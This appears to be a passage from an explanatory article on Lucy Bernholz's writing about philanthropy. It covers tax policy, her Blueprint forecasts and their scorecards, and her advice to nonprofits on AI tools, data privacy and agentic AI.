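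Bernholz also sees no clear line between charity and politics. This matches the experience of someone who wants less homelessness and might support a shelter, a candidate or both. There is still reason to separate the two in law, because blurring the line helps the kind of political donor who worried Bernholz after *Citizens United*.

Pearson, a former president of Philanthropic Foundations Canada, called *How We Give Now* thoughtful and provocative but suspected that its view of giving was more radical than many donors would accept. Heller found the examples compelling. The bookseller City Lights quotes a review in The Charity Report that called the book the year's most important on philanthropy. These reviewers wrote mainly about the generosity that official figures miss and said less about how to count it. The book also won a 2022 PROSE Award in economics.

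### Taxes, broadband and child care

*Reimagining Philanthropy* collects five articles that The Chronicle of Philanthropy published in August and September 2020, during the pandemic and the protests over racial injustice. Five large foundations had just promised an extra $1.2 billion in grants. Bernholz welcomed the money but thought the foundations were giving more without changing how they gave. She was more interested in practices like that of bail funds, which pass any surplus to other bail funds, and she asked whether foundations might pay reparations to the descendants of enslaved people whose labour had helped create the foundations' wealth.

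The third article, on taxes, is the most important. Bernholz did not object to proposals to adjust the charitable deduction, but she thought the main problem was how donors became so rich. She blamed weak taxes on estates, corporations and carried interest, the share of profits that investment managers receive for running a fund. In her account, these rules let a few people build enormous fortunes while schools, hospitals and care for the elderly lacked money. Some of the fortunes became foundations, and people turned to them when public services failed. Foundations could not fill the gap, as their own leaders admitted, and were less accountable to the public than governments.

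She accused the associations that lobby for foundations and nonprofits of neglecting these rules because they, at least in theory, produce more big philanthropy. The associations concentrated on issues such as deduction rates, how much of its endowment a foundation must pay out, and postage rates for charitable mail.

The usual defence of tax incentives is that they increase total giving. A donor who pays tax at 35 per cent and deducts a gift of $1,000 is only $650 worse off, and may give more as a result. Bernholz told Yoon that 92 per cent of people claim no such deduction and "couldn't care less" about it. In the Chronicle articles she also pointed to the many people who were supporting bail funds, mutual aid groups and local restaurants, apparently without considering their taxes. But this evidence is about the number of givers, and a small group of rich donors can supply a large share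 of the dollars. Those donors have the most to gain from a deduction, so the incentive could raise total giving even if almost everyone else ignored it.

In the last article Bernholz conceded part of this. She wrote that taxes designed to reduce inequality "might limit the growth of new philanthropic contributions", but she expected the combined resources to produce a fairer system of care, with more of the money under public control. She did not estimate how much giving would fall or how much revenue would rise. The result would also depend on how governments spent the money, and earlier in the series she had asked whether they would spend it on child care and health or keep putting it into policing. Reich's argument from pluralism is also relevant, because elected governments tend to pay for what majorities want, while a foundation can support a cause that most voters dislike.

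In the same article, she suggested that broadband access, universal child care or kindergarten might do more for civic participation than any tax benefit. She was more certain a year later, when she told Yoon she could think of ten policies that would do more to help people take part in their communities than changing the tax code would. In early 2022 she told Inside Philanthropy that foundations were neglecting child care, broadband and living wages because they believed the tax code was their area of policy.

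In one sense she is clearly right, since a parent with two small children can go to a school board meeting only if someone looks after them, and a tax deduction doesn't help with that. But Bernholz offered no evidence comparing the two policies, which also have different purposes. A deduction is meant to raise money, while child care frees up time, which some parents would spend on civic life and others on work or sleep. Universal child care would also need a great deal of public money, so her proposal raises the question of taxes on wealth, which she had accused philanthropy of ignoring.

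## The blog Philanthropy 2173, the annual Blueprint and her advice on AI

Bernholz tried out many of her ideas on her blog, Philanthropy 2173, before she put them into articles and books. She started it in 2002, according to a series of her posts from late 2022 that included *Grift Giving, buzzwords and Blueprint 2023* (2022). In December 2004 she was calling it Philanthropy 2225. The later name comes from Woody Allen's film *Sleeper*, set in 2173. In the scene she quoted, two people of that time are amazed that anyone once ate wheat germ for their health and avoided steak and hot fudge. She took the joke as advice for anyone who writes about the future, and told readers to keep a sense of humour about "how sure we are of what we say".

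Bernholz uses the blog to think aloud. In *Who is deciding?* (2020), she started from two headlines, one about tax officials wrongly telling nonprofits they had lost their exemption and the other about hate groups using commercial payment services. Governments set the limits of civil society partly by choosing which organisations to register. Bernholz noticed that companies can do something similar by cutting off an organisation's payments, as PayPal and Visa had done to WikiLeaks. She wondered whether the power to punish organisations was passing to private companies, and ended by asking readers what they thought.

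Bernholz had moved much of her commentary to Twitter, but returned to the blog in October 2022 in protest at Twitter's new owner, Elon Musk. In a post after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November, she coined "philanthro-grift" for the charitable giving of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. She thought his giving had helped to keep regulators and investors from looking closely.

According to the biography Bernholz printed in her forecasts, Fast Company named the blog "Best in Class" and HuffPost called her a "philanthropy game changer". It is unclear whether she still writes the blog, as no post from 2026 has been found.

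### The Blueprint and its predictions

In 2009 Bernholz gathered her blog posts into an annual forecast, which she published in 2010 as the first Blueprint. Other industries had such forecasts, and she thought philanthropy should have one too. The title came from her childhood as an architect's daughter. A blueprint guides future work and records decisions that people have already made. The editions were free to download. By the end of the series they had nearly 10,000 regular readers, according to Susan Joanis, a Canadian human rights lawyer whom Bernholz asked to review it.

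Each edition covered the year in its title and usually came out the December before. Bernholz wrote essays on the state of the field and listed ten buzzwords, some useful and some silly, leaving readers to decide which were which. In the 2025 list, "dandelion" means a programme that its backers hope will spread like seeds in the wind. Until the 2024 edition, she also made predictions for the coming year and included a scorecard for the previous year's predictions.

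The scorecard made it harder for Bernholz to forget her mistakes, but its value depended on how exact her predictions were. In October 2004 she had told blog readers that people would remember 2005 as the year the software industry "found and forever changed philanthropy", which no result could clearly prove wrong. In the 2020 edition she predicted a global recession that year, which was easier to check because economists have standard ways to measure one. In March she wrote that she was sad to have been right, though she would have earned the same mark whether or not she had foreseen the pandemic that caused the recession. She had also predicted that the recession would reveal how fragile nonprofits and foundations were, and in March she left that prediction open. To settle it, she would have needed to choose a measure in advance, such as the number of nonprofits that closed within two years.

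Her best-known correct prediction was also loosely worded. In Blueprint 2018 she wrote that the new American tax law would change the rules of the game for charitable giving. The law had raised the standard deduction, a fixed sum that taxpayers can subtract from their income without listing their expenses. By Bernholz's account, the share of taxpayers with a reason to list their gifts fell from about 25 per cent to less than 10 per cent. In Blueprint 2025 she cited a finding that the law had reduced giving by $20 billion, and reclassified her prediction as "correct". She chose that measure after making the prediction, but a fall of that size would convince most readers that she was right.

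It also weakens her argument that the deduction matters little because so few people claim it. If giving fell by $20 billion when people lost the deduction, the deduction had mattered a good deal to some of those who used to claim it.

Looking back over the whole series, Bernholz wrote that many predictions had been off by months or years and that many others "were just wrong, as the scorecards showed".

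### Why she stopped

Blueprint 2024, published at the end of 2023, contained a scorecard for the previous year but no new predictions. Forecasters normally feed past data into a model of how the world works, and Bernholz thought that both the data and the models had gone out of date. Joanis attributed the change to how fast AI was spreading. Bernholz listed more causes, including climate change, the pandemic and attacks on democratic institutions.

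Instead of predictions, she offered a chapter of critical questions for readers to consider in their own work. She also included worksheets for making sense of current events. In one exercise, a group looks for patterns in thirteen recent headlines and asks what part civil society played in each story. One headline reported that American nonprofits were lobbying less than they had twenty years earlier. Another was about lobbying by a think tank with links to the billionaires behind a Supreme Court case on taxing wealth. Together, they suggest that influence may have moved to places that the usual lobbying figures don't cover. The group then invents "wild cards", such as a worldwide ban on encryption or a law against anonymous donations, and considers how each would affect its plans. This resembles the scenarios that Bernholz and her co-authors wrote for community foundations in 2005.

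Bernholz kept making guesses after the scorecard ended. In Blueprint 2025, she expected charitable giving to fall in the last quarter of 2024, and thought the incoming Trump administration would use unfounded investigations to bankrupt nonprofits that served Black people, immigrants and other groups. The first guess is specific enough to check.

That edition appeared in January 2025, a month later than usual because long Covid had limited how much she could work. In it she announced, "I won't keep writing the Blueprint as I have." Some of the gaps she had seen in 2009 had closed, since philanthropy now had well-known data providers and many people making annual predictions. She had also finished the text two weeks after the 2024 presidential election, and was telling nonprofits that their opponents had become more powerful and their old methods were no longer adequate. She applied the same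 advice to the Blueprint. Several people had offered to take it over or turn it into something else, and she asked readers in a public survey whether it should continue. Joanis suggested an international team of contributors, or shorter papers on single subjects such as data privacy.

No later edition or successor is known. Her list of buzzwords for 2025 is still the first piece on her Chronicle of Philanthropy author page.

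### AI and the earlier waves of technology

Bernholz counted five waves of technology marketing between 2010 and 2024: social media, big data, blockchain, NFTs (digital certificates of ownership) and AI. Each time, she wrote, companies and consultants made big promises and brushed aside the risks. Nonprofits resisted, then adopted the product, then resigned themselves to it. In the surveys she had seen, more than two-thirds of nonprofits already used AI, although half of the respondents to one survey were unsure about it or thought its risks and rewards were about equal.

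This history is a good reason to distrust a sales pitch, but it can't be used to predict which products will last. By her account, NFTs deflated, while social media and big data became routine. AI has become routine too, and nonprofits now need rules for using it more than reminders about NFTs.

Bernholz's rules for AI are the ones she had long recommended for data. Nonprofits should put their mission first, plan for possible harm and stay as independent of suppliers as they can. For example, a women's shelter that wants a chatbot to summarise its case notes would first have to ask whether its clients had agreed to let the notes be shared outside the shelter, and whether the supplier could keep them or train on them. Good summaries would not make up for a bad answer to either question. Bernholz also wanted civil society to set limits on AI companies through regulators and the courts. She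 expected copyright lawsuits to affect how nonprofits share information, and noted the launch of Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that certifies AI systems trained only on work whose creators consented.

After the election, her concern about data became more political. She warned that the new administration might search foundations' grant databases for its enemies, and that companies' surveillance systems were now "effectively married" to those of many governments.

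She had tried AI herself for Blueprint 2025, when she loaded the earlier editions into NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents a user supplies, and asked it to analyse them. She learned very little and cut the results. But she still referred readers to the tool for a list of all her past buzzwords, and she posted an eight-minute recording of AI voices discussing the series on her blog. The trial was a hard test for the software, because nobody knew the material better than she did. Joanis, who had never read a Blueprint before, might have learned more from it. The trial also carried little privacy risk, since the Blueprints were already public.

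### Who governs a common resource

In a June 2024 essay for Alliance magazine, which she reprinted in Blueprint 2025, Bernholz asked what could count as a common good when people live both online and offline. She answered that a resource of any kind becomes common through the way people govern it. A pasture is common if the people who graze animals on it help make the rules, and the same test applies to an online encyclopedia.

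Her main example was the fediverse, a network of independently run servers that exchange social media posts. Anyone with the skill and money can set up a server, write its rules and invite others to join. People decide what to read and pass on, whereas on Meta's platforms the company makes the rules and its algorithms sort the posts. The contrast is real but slightly overstated. As Bernholz had explained on her blog in 2022, each host sets the rules for its own server, so an ordinary member has only as much say as the host allows. Members can move to another server more easily than they could leave Meta for an equivalent, but being able to leave doesn't itself give them a say in the rules.

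She also wrote that pursuing the common good depends on managing things in common, though the two are not the same. This goes too far, because a company can own a vaccine outright and still do a great deal of public good by selling it cheaply. Her test is more useful for identifying who could take a resource away. A nonprofit may be able to download an open AI model and run it on its own machines, where the developer can't withdraw it, but the nonprofit still had no say in how the developer trained it.

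Bernholz used OpenAI as an example of a business that uses the trust people place in nonprofits. She contrasted it with Signal, whose nonprofit structure she thought gave users some real protection from commercial pressure. She described OpenAI as a commercial enterprise "reaching for" a nonprofit halo, but it began as a nonprofit. She seems to have known this, because the same section traces its path from nonprofit to a company with capped profits. In late 2024 she thought it was heading for "full profit". In October 2025 OpenAI announced that its business had become a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The cap on investors' returns was removed, but the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a stake of about a quarter and the right to appoint the company's board. Bernholz was right about the cap, but wrong if she meant that the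 nonprofit would lose control. That control will protect the public only if the nonprofit's directors are willing to use it when doing so costs the company money.

Bernholz also worried about AI tools that advise donors, such as the Better Business Bureau's AskGive, a chatbot that suggests charities from the bureau's own database. It cannot recommend a charity that is missing from the database, and Bernholz expected the charities it did recommend to attract gifts that led to further recommendations, until a few well-resourced organisations received most of the money. The first problem is certain, though a printed guide has it too. The second arises only if the software rewards popularity or something money can buy, such as a better website. Bernholz thought it would, and predicted that nonprofits would spend staff time rewriting their websites for AI, as they had for search engines. A charity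 with two employees has little time for that.

She was harsher about "autonomous fundraisers", AI avatars that talk to donors on a charity's behalf. She called them an awful idea and expected them to "backfire spectacularly", because fundraisers had been saying they wanted closer relationships with donors.

### The advice to avoid AI platforms

In 2024 Bernholz was still explaining how nonprofits could use AI carefully. A year later she was advising them not to use AI platforms at all, according to Weiss (2025), in *AI Deserves CEO-Level Attention, Now*. Lowell Weiss, who advises philanthropists, had interviewed fifteen leaders for the Center for Effective Philanthropy, and his article covers Bernholz in one sentence. It quotes her only as saying "Agentic AI is not your friend". Agentic AI is software that carries out a series of steps for its user, such as reading messages and sending replies.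 The advice to avoid AI platforms altogether is in Weiss's words, and he doesn't report her reasons.

Almost all the others told Weiss that the sector must engage with AI. Chantal Forster, who advises foundation chief executives on AI, said that engaging "doesn't equal endorsement" and that nonprofits had to help shape a fairer future for AI. But engaging can mean using the products or trying to influence the rules, and Bernholz had for years urged nonprofits to try to influence the rules. An organisation can lobby for limits on facial recognition without buying the technology. Forster's argument is stronger if people who never use AI misunderstand it and so argue for bad rules. Alicia Morrison of the aid organisation Mercy Corps made a similar point, warning that executives would have to make decisions about AI and that hiding from it did them no good.

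Morrison also gave the best example of a benefit. After war broke out in Sudan in 2023, Mercy Corps obtained ten years of satellite images that showed crop health from the way plants reflect light. It used AI to compare current crops with those of earlier years, and its team could see the areas where people were most vulnerable marked in red. This answers the suspicion that nonprofits buy AI without knowing what to do with it. It has less to do with Bernholz's other worries, because comparing pictures of fields involves no client records and doesn't require an agent that can act by itself. Weiss gives no figures for how much sooner help arrived or how many people it reached.

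Weiss's interviewees partly agreed with her about private data. He concluded that no AI platform was safe for it, and recommended either removing names and other identifying details or using a "closed" system. Jessica Paulson of Equal Opportunity Schools, an education nonprofit, described one such system, which keeps her organisation's data in a separate area of a cloud service that no other customer can enter. This deals with the fear that a supplier will feed a nonprofit's records into a public chatbot, but the records are still on a company's servers, where a government can demand them. Removing names also helps, but in a small town a person's age, school and illness may be enough to identify them.

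Weiss also advised keeping "a human in the loop" to check what AI produces. This is sensible for a chatbot that drafts a letter, but harder with agents, whose main attraction is that nobody has to approve each step. His advice is therefore a stronger objection to a ban on every AI platform than to Bernholz's warning about agents.

Few nonprofits have followed such a ban. Communications Network's *The Ground Is Shifting. Do More Than Take Notes* cites a 2026 study in which 92 per cent of nonprofits used AI in some way, but only 7 per cent reported a major strategic impact and 4 per cent had documented, repeatable ways of working with it. The article treats this as a reason to go further. Bernholz could cite the same figures as evidence that nonprofits had again bought a product before deciding what it was for. The study doesn't show which interpretation is right, because a small effect could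 mean that the tools don't help nonprofits much or that most nonprofits have barely learned to use them.

The 92 per cent figure also depends on a broad definition of use. In *Don't Presuppose AI Has an Inevitably Positive Purpose*, Hauser (2026) cited a recent Center for Effective Philanthropy report as showing that nonprofits were mostly not building AI into their daily operations. An employee who sometimes asks a chatbot to shorten an email might count as using AI in the study behind the 92 per cent figure but not in the Center's. The Center also found that few foundations paid for their grantees' use of AI.

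Others shared Bernholz's scepticism. Jeff Hauser, who runs a group that scrutinises corporate influence on government, objected to the assumption that AI must have a positive purpose. In *When Is AI in the Public's Interest?*, McFerrin (2026) told foundations that claims about the technology were "louder than the evidence" and that people with a financial interest in faster adoption were driving much of the debate.

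Forster's later argument is harder for those who abstain from AI to answer. In *AI Is Reshaping the World*, Forster and Iyer (2026) wrote that foundations had to look beyond AI's use as an office tool and examine how it was changing the problems they were trying to solve. A foundation that pays for bookkeeping training has to know whether employers will still hire bookkeepers, even if its own staff never open a chatbot. Bernholz's advice protects the foundation's files but does not help it decide whether to keep funding the training.

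None of these replies removes her objection to depending on a few companies. A nonprofit could address much of it by running an open model on its own computers, which would keep its records from a supplier and fit her earlier advice to be as independent as possible. But someone has to install, secure and maintain the model. Bridgespan's *Choosing Your AI Path* notes that many nonprofits have underinvested in technology and the staff to run it, often for lack of funding, and accepts that AI may not be the most urgent need for some of them.
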